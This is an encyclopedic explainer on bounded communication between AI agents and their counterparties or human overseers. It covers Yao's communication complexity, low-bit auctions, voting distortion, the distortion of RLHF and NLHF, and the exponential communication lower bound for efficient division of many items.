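# Bounded communication between AI agents and their counterparties or overseers

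## What does it mean for an agent's communication to be bounded?

Communication is bounded when two parties can exchange only a limited amount of information before one of them has to act. AI agents are AI systems that act or bargain on someone's behalf. The limit matters for them because they have to fit what a person wants, or what they are about to do, into messages of finite size. Researchers studied such limits long before language models existed. Claude Shannon founded information theory in the late 1940s to measure how much information a message can carry. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science that dates from 1979, studies how much information two parties must exchange to solve a problem together. Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules under which people with private preferences reach a good joint decision.

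Suppose an agent buys supplies for a firm. It negotiates with a counterparty, either the supplier or the supplier's own agent, that has its own preferences. The firm may want toner only if new printers come with it, and may pay extra for delivery this week. The supplier has old stock to clear and a van that is full until Thursday. Neither side knows the other's situation, but whether a deal is good depends on both.

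An agent may also report to an overseer, a person who can stop it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has worked this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. The overseer makes the final decision rather than bargaining with the agent, but has to decide based on a few lines of text. The agent may know much more than the overseer about what the command will do, but much less about what the overseer wants.

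### Three sources of the bound

The most visible source of a bound is a cap on the channel, such as an order form with fixed fields or a maximum message length. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, so designers usually state the cap in tokens. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) let language-model agents send each other no more than 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens per task and withheld any message that went over the limit.

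A complete message can still fail because its reader has limited attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company takes this as a sign that manual review can become a habit, and its engineers speak of "approval fatigue". The figure alone does not prove inattention, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve.

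Language models have a similar weakness when they read. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another knew which entry mattered. The whole table fitted into a 256-token message. The model that read it, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all 25 when limited to 32,768. The sample is small, but the three errors came from the reader, because the message contained the whole table.

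The agent's computation also limits what it can communicate. In *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (2006), a survey of the economic theory, Segal points out that people may have to spend effort to learn their own preferences. The purchasing agent cannot tell the supplier what toner and printers are worth together until it has worked that out, perhaps from the firm's printing records. A language model does such work within a context of limited size. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) quantifies the effect of this limit in a mathematical model. For one kind of computation of size n, an agent whose context holds only C units, with no lasting memory outside it, needs roughly n/C times as many calls to the language model as an agent with ample memory, because it has to recompute what it could not keep.

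Raising the limit on how much an agent can send helps only where that limit was the obstacle to communication. A longer report may even leave a tired overseer worse off.

### Yao's model

The theory of communication complexity leaves aside attention and computing and counts only the bits sent over the channel. A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. In *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979), the computer scientist Andrew Yao considered two people who each know one whole number and want to work out something that depends on both. They send each other one bit at a time, and Yao asked for the smallest number of bits they need.

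Each party in this model holds a private input that the other cannot see. Only the bits they exchange are counted, not the computation they do. The parties also cooperate fully, so neither lies even when it would gain from lying.

In the purchasing example, a party's private input is its valuation, a list of what each possible outcome, or each bundle (any set of the items on offer), is worth to it. The welfare of an outcome is the sum of what it is worth to all the parties. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015), a set of lecture notes, treats finding the division of goods with the highest welfare as a problem of Yao's kind. The model also fits the agent and its overseer. The agent's input is what it knows about the effects of a command, the overseer's input is what the overseer wants, and the agent and overseer have to work out whether the command should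 run.

The parties follow a protocol, a set of rules that determine who sends what and when, given the messages so far. A party's next message can depend only on its own input and those earlier messages. Each step of the exchange is a round. *Communication and information complexity* (Braverman, 2022) describes a protocol as a tree. Every fork belongs to one party, who picks a branch by sending a 0 or a 1, and every end point carries an answer. The length of the longest path through the tree is the largest number of bits the parties may have to send. The communication complexity of a problem is the smallest such length among all protocols that solve it.

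To prove an upper bound of 50 bits for a problem, one only has to give a protocol that solves it with 50. A lower bound is a proof that no protocol can solve the problem with fewer than a stated number of bits. Lower bounds are often harder to find because the proof has to rule out every possible protocol. If parties with unlimited computing power cannot manage with fewer bits, real agents cannot either, so a lower bound also holds in practice. An upper bound that assumes unlimited computing power may not, since the protocol might require a calculation that no real agent can finish.

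### What counts as cost and as success

Suppose the supplier owns a spare pump, which should go to whichever party values it more. Each party's valuation is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Segal uses an example of this form to show how an ascending auction can decide who gets the pump. The price starts at 0. The supplier says "raise" if its valuation exceeds the price and "stop" if not. The firm does the same at a price of 1, and the supplier again at a price of 2. Whoever says "stop" gives up the pump. If the supplier says "raise" at 2, it gets the pump.

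Each of these words is one bit, so the auction takes 1, 2 or 3 bits, depending on the valuations. The worst case is 3 bits. The average depends on how likely each valuation is, and comes close to 1 bit if low valuations are very likely. Theorists normally quote the worst case, which guarantees an upper limit without any assumption about likelihoods but can overstate how many bits everyday cases need.

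The number of bits needed also depends on how much error is allowed. Suppose that the firm and the supplier want to check that their copies of a price list, each n bits long, are identical. Braverman shows that they need n + 1 bits if they may never err, because one side has to send the entire list and the other has to reply. If they may err with a small probability, they can compare short fingerprints of the lists (hashes), which takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey of the complexity theorist's research, gives the usual standard for such protocols, which is that the chance of a right answer must be high on every input, not just on typical ones.

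Another way to relax the goal is to accept an outcome slightly worse than the best. If valuations of the pump can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no fixed number of bits guarantees that it goes to the party that values it more, because the two valuations can be arbitrarily close. Segal lets welfare fall short of the maximum by up to a small amount ε. The firm can then send its valuation rounded to a multiple of ε, and the supplier replies by naming the owner. With ε at 0.01, the firm chooses among about a hundred values, which takes 7 bits, and the reply brings the total to 8.

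### The counting rule

There are 2^c different strings of c bits, so seven bits, which form 128 strings, are enough to represent a hundred values. If an agent has K possible preferences and a single message must let the reader tell them all apart, each preference needs its own string, so 2^c must be at least K. The message therefore needs log2 K bits, rounded up to a whole number. (The logarithm log2 K is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach K.) The same limit applies to conversations because, as Roughgarden notes, a protocol that uses c bits can produce at most 2^c different transcripts.

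Suppose the purchasing agent ranks 10 suppliers from best to worst, without ties. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. Sending one takes 22 bits, because 21 bits can distinguish only 2,097,152 rankings and 22 bits can distinguish 4,194,304. A valuation takes more bits because it also specifies how much better one supplier is than the next. If the firm scores each supplier with a whole number from 0 to 100, there are 101^10 possible score sheets, so the message needs 67 bits.

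When some preferences are likelier than others, an agent can send fewer bits on average by giving the likely ones shorter strings. For example, if the firm's favourite is one of four suppliers, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 use 1.75 bits on average, while strings of equal length would use 2. However, the worst case rises from 2 bits to 3. Shannon's entropy is the general form of this average, the sum of p log2(1/p) over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each. The best code for a single message has an average length within one bit of the entropy.

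### From tokens to bits

A token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, so by the counting rule a token from a vocabulary of V carries at most log2 V bits. The OLMo 2 model uses 100,278 distinct tokens (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*), so each token can carry at most 16.6 bits, and a message of 1,000 tokens at most about 17,000. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how language models pass information to one another, gives the usual range as 15 to 17 bits per token. Two tokens could therefore encode the ranking of 10 suppliers.

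Ordinary prose carries far less, because a reader can guess much of it in advance. A token that the reader expected with probability p carries only log2(1/p) bits, so one with an even chance of coming next carries 1 bit instead of 17. Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of printed English and estimated that each letter carries about 1 bit, against the 4.8 bits that 26 letters and a space could carry. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of human guessers. They measured an average of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token on 925 fiction stories. A thousand tokens of such prose carry about 3,700 bits, less than a quarter of the maximum.

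Longer texts carry even less information per letter, since context helps the reader guess what comes next. Scheibner and colleagues found that ordinary web text was still growing more predictable after about 10,000 characters. Language models don't write more densely than people. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.74 bits per character for long texts by GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose.

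Even 3.7 bits per token is too high an estimate of what prose reveals about a preference, because many of those bits only distinguish between wordings that mean the same thing. Consider the sentence "We would prefer the third supplier, provided that it can deliver by Friday." Its 15 or so tokens could carry about 250 bits. If the supplier's agent already expected the sentence to name one of ten suppliers and one of seven days, it learns only which of 70 possibilities is true, which is about 6 bits.

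Two agents can agree on a denser code than prose. Chu and Shen packed their table into hexadecimal digits, each worth 4 bits, and models can also exchange their internal numerical states directly. Liu puts the raw size of one such state at more than 40,000 bits, although that figure measures storage, not usable information. A human overseer cannot easily read either form, so messages to an overseer mostly have to stay in prose, even though it is more redundant.

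### Describing a preference and finding a good outcome

A negotiator rarely needs to know all of the other side's preferences to reach a good outcome, and communicating only what is needed can take far fewer bits. If the choice among 10 suppliers depends only on the firm's ranking, the purchasing agent can name the favourite in 4 bits instead of sending the full ranking in 22. With 30 suppliers, naming the favourite takes 5 bits and sending the ranking takes 108.

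The parties can still save bits when the right outcome depends on both of them. If each values the pump at 0, 1, 2 or 3, announcing both valuations takes 4 bits. Segal gives a protocol that uses only 2. The firm says whether its valuation is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and the supplier then names the owner. After "low", the supplier hands over the pump only if its own valuation is 0. After "high", it keeps the pump only if its own valuation is 3. The pump always goes to a party that values it at least as much as the other does, even though the firm never states its exact valuation.

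No protocol can use fewer than 2 bits in the worst case. If two of the four cases with equal valuations, say both 1 and both 2, led to the same transcript, each party would send the same bits whether its valuation was 1 or 2. The transcript would then also be the same when the firm's valuation was 1 and the supplier's 2, and when these were reversed. Those two unequal cases would end with the same owner, which would be wrong in one of them. The four equal cases therefore need four different transcripts, which take 2 bits.

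Protocols of this kind save bits by leaving out information that can no longer affect the decision. Nisan and Segal (2006) observe in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that a party need not report its value for an outcome once earlier messages have shown that the outcome cannot be the best. The savings vary with the problem. When valuations over many items are unrestricted, finding the best division of the items can require as many bits as fully describing one party's valuation.

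## What can an agent convey with only a few bits?

Selling one item takes far fewer bits than dividing many, because each bidder's valuation is then a single number. In *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication*, Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal (2011) study how well such a sale can go when each bidder can send only t bits, which allows k = 2^t possible messages. Bidders send their messages at the same time, and an auctioneer then decides who gets the item. Blumrosen and colleagues judge an auction by its average rather than worst-case welfare, and mostly assume that the designer knows how likely each valuation is.

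### One bit per bidder

Suppose the supplier offers its spare pump to two firms, X and Y, whose agents bid for it. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. Without any messages, the auctioneer has to pick a firm blindly, and expected welfare is 0.5. An auctioneer who knew both valuations would always pick the firm with the higher one, and expected welfare would be 2/3 (0.667).

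Each agent can use one bit to say whether its firm's valuation is above 1/2 ("high") or below it ("low"). The four combinations of answers are equally likely. If at least one firm is high, a high firm gets the pump and values it at 3/4 on average. If both are low, the firm that gets it values it at 1/4 on average. Expected welfare is therefore (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1/4)/4 = 0.625, so two bits in total close three quarters of the gap between 0.5 and 0.667.

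The auctioneer can do better with the same two bits by favouring one firm. Y gets the pump whenever the answers match, so X wins only if X says "high" and Y says "low". If Y's threshold starts at 1/2, a low Y has an average valuation of 1/4. X should win against a low Y whenever its valuation exceeds 1/4, so its agent should say "high" from 1/4 upwards. But then a high X has an average valuation of 5/8, so Y's agent should say "high" only above 5/8, which changes the best threshold for X. The adjustments settle where X's threshold x equals the average valuation of a low Y, and Y's threshold y equals the average valuation of a high X. This gives x = y/2 and y = (1 + x)/2, so x = 1/3 and y = 2/3.

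| X's message | Y's message | Probability | Winner | Winner's average valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 2/9 | Y | 1/3 |
| low | high | 1/9 | Y | 5/6 |
| high | low | 4/9 | X | 2/3 |
| high | high | 2/9 | Y | 5/6 |

Multiplying the last column by the probabilities and adding up gives 35/54, or 0.648. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that no other auction in which the bidders each send one bit at the same time has a higher expected welfare, even if the auctioneer may toss coins.

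Unequal thresholds help because they cut the range of valuations into more pieces. With both thresholds at 1/2, the auctioneer can make a mistake whenever the two valuations lie in the same half, which happens half the time. Thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 create three pieces, and a mistake is possible only when both valuations lie in the same third. Mistakes are therefore rarer, and the average loss from each is smaller because two valuations in the same third are closer together. With p equal pieces, the chance of sharing a piece is 1/p and the average loss in that case is 1/(6p), so the expected loss is 1/(6p²). That is 1/24 for two pieces and 1/54 for three. The drawback is that Y gets the pump five times out of nine, although nothing distinguishes the firms beforehand.

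An agent can do no better with its one bit than to report whether its valuation is above a threshold. If the strategy of Y's agent and the auctioneer's rule are fixed, the expected welfare from each message X's agent might send is X's valuation v times its chance of winning, plus what Y contributes when Y wins. This is a straight line in v. In the example, if X's agent sends "low", the pump always goes to Y and expected welfare is 1/2. If it sends "high", X wins when Y is low, which has probability 2/3, and expected welfare is 2v/3 + 5/18. "High" is therefore better exactly when v is above 1/3. With k messages there are k lines, and each is highest on at most one interval of valuations, so the agent does best by reporting which interval contains its valuation. The auctioneer can also use these messages to set prices that make honest reporting each bidder's best choice, so honesty requires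 no extra bits here.

### More bits, more bidders and more rounds

If each of the two agents has k messages, their thresholds can alternate and cut the range into 2k − 1 equal pieces. With two bits each, X's thresholds are 1/7, 3/7 and 5/7, and Y's are 2/7, 4/7 and 6/7. The expected loss is 1/(6(2k − 1)²), which is 1/294 for two bits each and 1/1,350 for three. Each further bit roughly doubles the number of pieces, which cuts the loss to about a quarter. With four bits each, the auction loses less than 0.03% of the possible welfare.

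For any fixed number of bidders with independent valuations, the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/k² if the designer knows the probabilities of those valuations, whatever they are. A designer who does not know them can space the thresholds evenly, which keeps the loss below 1/k. Blumrosen and colleagues show that no auction can guarantee a faster rate without that knowledge, so an extra bit only halves the guaranteed limit on the loss. An auctioneer who already knows roughly what the bidders are likely to pay can therefore manage with shorter messages.

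Limiting each bidder to one bit also causes a smaller loss when there are many bidders. If n bidders have valuations distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the best one-bit auction loses at most 9/n. It ranks the bidders and gives each a different threshold, which amounts to offering the item to one bidder after another at a falling price. If all bidders use the same threshold, the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to (log n)/n.

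The agents can also take turns. Suppose X's agent speaks first, with a threshold of 1/2, and Y's agent hears the answer. Y's agent then compares its firm's valuation with X's average, which is 1/4 after "low" and 3/4 after "high", and Y gets the pump if its valuation is higher. The three thresholds create four pieces, so the expected loss falls from 1/54 to 1/96 with the same two bits. (Blumrosen and colleagues give the welfare as 0.653, but the cases add up to 21/32, or 0.656.)

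Taking turns saves few bits in this problem, because a bidder can cover every possible conversation in one message. In each conversation, the bidder would compare its valuation with certain thresholds. It can instead collect all these thresholds at the outset and report which interval between them contains its valuation. Y's agent would name one of three intervals (below 1/4, between 1/4 and 3/4, or above 3/4), which takes 2 bits instead of 1. With n bidders, simultaneous messages need at most about n times as many bits as a conversation, though for some other problems the difference is exponential.

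### What a vote leaves out

Bits are harder to save when a preference consists of more than one number, as it does when many people choose among several options. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent asks 100 employees to choose between two suppliers, A and B, with a one-bit vote each. 51 employees value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins by 51 votes to 49, but its welfare, or total value to the employees, is 51 × 0.51 = 26.01, while B's is 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 73.99.

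Distortion measures this kind of loss as the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare of the option chosen, which here is 73.99/26.01, or about 2.8. A distortion of 1 means nothing was lost. The distortion of a voting rule is the highest ratio that any set of valuations can produce. For a majority vote between two options, where each voter's values add up to 1, it is 3. At least half the voters value the winner at 0.5 or more, so the winner has at least a quarter of the total value and the loser has at most three quarters.

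The losses can be much larger with more options. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues studied how low a voting rule can keep distortion when each voter may send only a given number of bits. In their model, every voter divides a total value of 1 among m options, and all voters answer the same question.

The shortest familiar ballot names only the voter's favourite among m options. It takes log2 m bits, and its distortion grows in proportion to m². Suppose 1,000 voters choose among 10 options, and each option gets about 100 votes. The winner's supporters may value every option at 0.1, and everyone else may value the winner at 0, so the winner's welfare is only 10. Another option may be worth 1 to each of its own 100 supporters, almost 0.5 to each of the 800 who voted for the other eight options, and 0.1 to each of the winner's supporters.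 Its welfare is about 510, which makes the distortion about 51.

With one more bit, voters can also say whether their favourite is worth more than 1/√m to them, and distortion then grows only as m√m. A full ranking takes far more bits but doesn't show how strongly voters feel, and rules that pick a winner from rankings without using chance still have a distortion of order m². *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) gives √m as the lower limit for ranking-based rules that do use chance.

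Rough values for the options are more useful than an exact ranking. In the ballot that Mandal and colleagues designed, voters pick their favourite options and place each in one of several value brackets. If they do this for all m options, with about log m brackets, distortion stays below a constant, regardless of the number of options. This takes on the order of m log log m bits, compared with m log m for a ranking.

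*Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, 2020) works out how many bits each voter must send to guarantee a distortion of d. With m options, it takes about m/d bits if the question is fixed in advance, and about m/d³ if the designer draws it at random, for instance by asking only about some randomly chosen options. For 1,000 options and a distortion of 5, that gives 200 bits and 8 bits. Both formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they are better for estimating how the number of bits grows than for estimating the number itself. Halving the distortion takes about twice as many bits with a fixed question and eight times as many with a random one.

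Ballots that save the most bits may suit software better than people. *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* warns that they can be unintuitive and hard for people to fill in. An agent that votes on someone's behalf could fill one in easily, but only if it already knew how much that person valued each option.

These lower bounds also assume that all voters map their valuations to votes in the same way. Caragiannis and Procaccia showed in 2011 that without this assumption, log2 m bits per voter can be enough for low distortion. In one of their schemes, each voter picks an option at random, with a probability equal to the value the voter assigns it. An option's expected number of votes then equals its welfare. In the vote on suppliers, A would get about 26 votes and B about 74. One bit per voter was therefore enough to find the better supplier, and the majority vote went wrong because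 of how the voters used that bit.

Another way to lower distortion is to assume more about preferences. In metric voting, voters and candidates are points in a space, voters prefer closer candidates, and distortion compares total distances. Even then, deterministic rules can have high distortion when voters send only a few bits. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) proves that if each voter sends b bits in a single round, a deterministic rule has a distortion of at least (2n − 4)/b − 1 for n candidates. With 100 candidates and 7 bits, enough to name a favourite, that is 27. Choosing the favourite of one randomly drawn voter achieves low distortion with very little communication. A deterministic rule has to hear from many more voters, because those who stay silent might all prefer the loser. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) shows that such a rule needs at least half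 a bit per voter on average to keep distortion down to 3, however many rounds the vote has.

### Training on one-bit comparisons

Developers of language models also rely on one-bit votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much welfare this method can lose when users disagree.

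They assume that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses partly at random. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, a user who values two answers at u and w chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u − w))), where β measures how reliably choices follow valuations. At β = 4.6, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99% of the time, but chooses almost at random between two answers of nearly equal value.

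This randomness is useful because it makes the strength of preferences visible in the totals. If the 100 employees chose between suppliers this way, the 51 who slightly prefer A would pick it only 52% of the time, and the other 49 would pick B 99% of the time. B would get about 73% of the votes.

However, the totals understate strong preferences. At β = 4.6, a difference in value of 0.1 moves the probability 11 percentage points away from 50%, while a difference of 1 moves it only 49 points. Suppose that 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so every pair of answers splits the users about evenly. The special answer has an average value of 0.19, against 0.08 for the others, but it can't be identified from the comparisons. If there are many answers, any training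 method will usually miss it and settle on an answer whose average value is lower by a factor of about 2.3.

Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) when there are many possible answers. This bound is 2.34 at β = 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large. Collecting comparisons from more users does not lower it. The proof covers every method if each user makes a single comparison, but with more comparisons per user it covers only methods that give little weight to an answer that loses to every other answer head to head. The loss comes from pooling different people. If a single overseer made the same noisy comparisons many times, the frequencies would reveal how its valuations differ, at a rate that depends on the capacity of its feedback.

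RLHF can do much worse than this limit, because it fits one set of scores to everybody's choices as if a single user had made them. Developers usually also keep the trained model close to the original, and under that constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. For example, suppose the original model almost never gives a certain popular answer, and users have mostly compared two other answers with that one. The first is worth a little to most users, and the second is worth a lot to a tiny minority. Nearly everyone prefers the popular answer to both, but the second beats it slightly more often than the first does, and so gets a higher score. The model cannot switch to the popular answer because it has to stay close to the original, so training pushes it towards the second.

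An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons, rather than assigning scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit that applies to all methods, even when the model must stay close to the original. Their results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' pairwise votes and fits scores in the same way as RLHF. In the worst case, its top model could give users only about 1/β as much value on average as another model on the list.

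These results describe worst cases and don't measure any deployed model. The analysis treats one prompt at a time and gives all users the same β. It also assumes that users answer sincerely, though *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that other researchers study labelers who misreport on purpose. The exponential result for RLHF depends on users having compared a different mix of answers than the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two mixes match. The basic limitation is less in doubt, since the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also concludes that populations with very different welfare can produce identical comparisons.

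*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reduces the loss by using what a system already knows about its users, such as their settings or stored memories. The method still takes one comparison per user, but it can give different answers to different groups, even if the groups overlap. It guarantees every group the distortion limit that NLHF achieves for the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

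A test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person from them. The average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08 with the method, 1.12 when the coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with NLHF, which learns a single policy for everyone. NLHF was therefore worse for the worst-off group than learning nothing. All of these losses are small, even though the simulated choices were free of noise, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee.

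## How many bits does a good deal over many items take?

A valuation of m items can contain a separate number for each of the 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, which is more than a billion numbers for 30 items. Buyers and sellers of many goods exchange much less information, mostly prices, and economists have long asked whether prices are enough.

### Prices as short messages

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planning board could collect everything people know about their own needs and circumstances. In a market they don't have to report it, because prices sum up what each person needs to know about everyone else. If toner becomes scarce, its price rises, and the purchasing firm prints less without having to learn why toner is scarce.

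Leonid Hurwicz put this idea into mathematical form in 1960. He described an economy as a process in which people who know only their own situation exchange messages until they settle on an allocation. This made it possible to compare markets with other systems by the size of their messages. *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (Mount and Reiter, 1974) asked whether any system could match competitive markets with smaller messages. It studied economies in which people trade goods but do not produce them, and required an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. It found that no system meeting this requirement uses smaller messages than competitive markets do, where size is roughly how many independent numbers a message contains.

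Measuring communication by counting numbers instead of bits can understate it, because one number can encode several. For example, 0.12 and 0.34 can be interleaved as 0.1324. Mount and Reiter ruled this out by requiring messages to vary continuously with people's circumstances. However, Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, points out that such conditions usually also rule out messages about indivisible goods, such as "you get the printer". The early results also assume convex preferences, which roughly means that people like a balanced mixture of goods at least as much as an extreme one. A firm that wants toner only if it gets printers may not fit that assumption. A proof that prices are the smallest messages also does not show that they are necessary, since a slightly longer exchange might find the best outcome without revealing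 any prices.

### Why every efficient protocol reveals prices

Nisan and Segal ruled out that possibility for problems where the goal is to maximise welfare. They proved that if a protocol always finds the best outcome, its transcript contains enough information to work out prices that support this outcome. Prices support an outcome if, at those prices, no party would prefer a different one and no other outcome would bring in more revenue.

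The two-bit protocol for the spare pump, for example, reveals a price even though neither party mentions one. If the firm says "low" (0 or 1) and the supplier keeps the pump, the firm's valuation is at most 1 and the supplier's is at least 1. At a price of 1, the firm would not want to buy and the supplier would not want to sell. The other three transcripts reveal prices of 0, 2 and 3 in the same way.

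The general proof uses the fact that each party sees only its own valuation and the earlier messages. Any firm valuation that fits the transcript could therefore occur with any supplier valuation that fits it, and the chosen outcome must be the best for every such pair. For any alternative outcome, the most the firm could gain from switching cannot exceed the least the supplier could lose, or switching would sometimes raise welfare. At a price between these two amounts, neither party wants to switch. Repeating the comparison for every alternative gives a complete price list.

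This proof doesn't depend on anyone lying, so even perfectly honest agents have to discover prices to find the best deal. Prices are therefore more than a way to make selfish people behave well, which is how they are often seen.

The prices can be far more complicated than one number per item. Suppose the supplier offers a printer and a toner cartridge to two firms. Firm X values the pair at 3 and either item alone at 0. Firm Y values either item, or the pair, at 2. The best outcome gives both items to X, for a welfare of 3. With one price per item, each item would have to cost at least 2 to keep Y from buying, so the pair would cost X at least 4, more than it is worth. The supplier needs a separate price for the pair and a separate price list for each firm. X's list could price the pair at 3 and a single item at 1, and Y's list could price any purchase at 2.

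With unrestricted valuations, an efficient protocol for two parties has to reveal a price for each of the 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles of m items. Nisan and Segal show that for every price list in which adding items to a bundle never lowers its price, there is a pair of valuations for which only that list works. The protocol must be able to convey any such list, so in the worst case it takes as much communication as sending one party's full valuation.

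Segal extended the result to other goals, including allocations in which nobody envies anyone else and stable matchings, such as those between workers and firms. In these problems, the prices may be a set of options from which each party chooses. A stable matching needs only simple sets, and if preferences have a suitable form, a standard procedure finds one with exponentially less communication than describing the preferences in full. Dividing items is hard when preferences over bundles are unrestricted, because the supporting prices are as complicated as the preferences.

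### A proof of the exponential bound

The same difficulty appears when the communication is counted in bits. Suppose the firm and the supplier have to divide m items between them, where m is even, and both value bundles by the same simple rules. A bundle of fewer than m/2 items is worth 0, a bundle of more than m/2 items is worth 1, and each bundle of exactly m/2 items is worth either 0 or 1, independently of the others. There are C(m, m/2) bundles of exactly m/2 items, so there are 2^C(m, m/2) possible valuations. With four items, there are six pairs and therefore 2^6 = 64 valuations.

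Every valuation v has a dual v*, defined by v*(S) = 1 − v(Sᶜ), where Sᶜ is the set of items not in S. The dual is a valuation of the same kind. If S contains fewer than half the items, Sᶜ contains more than half, so v*(S) = 1 − 1 = 0. If S contains more than half, v*(S) = 1 − 0 = 1.

Suppose the firm has valuation v, the supplier has v*, and the firm receives S. Welfare is then v(S) + v*(complement of S) = v(S) + 1 − v(S) = 1. This holds for every S, so all divisions are equally good.

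Suppose that, for two different valuations v and w, the pairs (v, v*) and (w, w*) produce the same transcript. The firm then sends the same bits with v as with w, and the supplier sends the same bits with v* as with w*, so the mixed pairs (v, w*) and (w, v*) also produce this transcript. All four pairs therefore end in the same division, in which the firm receives some bundle S.

Since v and w differ, they assign different values to at least one half-size bundle T. Say v(T) = 1 and w(T) = 0. For the pair (v, w*), giving T to the firm yields v(T) + 1 − w(T) = 2, the highest welfare possible. A protocol that always finds the best division must also reach 2 for this pair, which requires v(S) = 1 and w(S) = 0. But for the pair (w, v*), the same division yields w(S) + 1 − v(S) = 0, although giving the firm everything would yield 1. The protocol therefore misses the best division for (w, v*), so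 (v, v*) and (w, w*) cannot share a transcript.

Each of the 2^C(m, m/2) pairs therefore needs its own transcript. By the counting rule, the protocol needs at least C(m, m/2) bits in the worst case, however many rounds it takes. This number nearly doubles with every additional item. The table converts it into tokens at two rates: 17 bits per token, the most a token can carry, and 3.7 bits per token, the rate measured for ordinary fiction.

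| Items | Bits needed | Tokens at 17 bits | Tokens at 3.7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 252 | 15 | 69 |
| 20 | 184,756 | 11,000 | 50,000 |
| 30 | 155,117,520 | 9 million | 42 million |
| 40 | 138 billion | 8 billion | 37 billion |

Nisan and Segal calculate that a typist would need 164 years to enter the bits for 40 items.

A mediator who already knew both valuations could not reduce the number of bits the bound requires. If the mediator announced the best division with a justification, and each party checked it against its own valuation, the same proof would apply to the announcements, so proving that a division is the best takes as many bits as the bound requires for finding it.

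Allowing a small chance of error does not help much either. A welfare of 2 is possible only if the firm values some half-size bundle and the supplier values the other half, so the parties have to check whether two very long lists share an entry. Short fingerprints can show whether two lists are identical, but not whether two different lists share an entry. Nisan and Segal prove that the number of bits stays exponential for randomized protocols, and that for some probability distributions even the average number is exponential, though they do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

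### What a less than perfect deal costs

The proof also covers protocols that only guarantee more than half of the best welfare. For the pair (v, w*), the best welfare is 2 and welfare can only be 0, 1 or 2, so such a protocol would still have to reach 2. It would then end with 0 for the pair (w, v*), as before.

Two parties can get at least half of the best possible welfare with little communication. Each states what all the items together are worth to it, and the one with the higher number takes everything. No division can give either party more than its own stated value, so the winner's value is at least half of the best total. If valuations are unrestricted, guaranteeing more than half takes a protocol whose length is exponential in the number of items.

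With n parties and m items, selling everything as one bundle guarantees 1/n of the best welfare. Nisan and Segal show that any better guarantee takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with m/n². Their hard cases use a long list of ways to split the items into n shares, where any two shares from different splits overlap. Each party wants its own share from certain splits. If every party wants its share from the same split, welfare can reach n. If no two parties want shares from the same split, only one party can be satisfied and welfare is 1. A protocol that guarantees more than 1/n has to distinguish these two cases.

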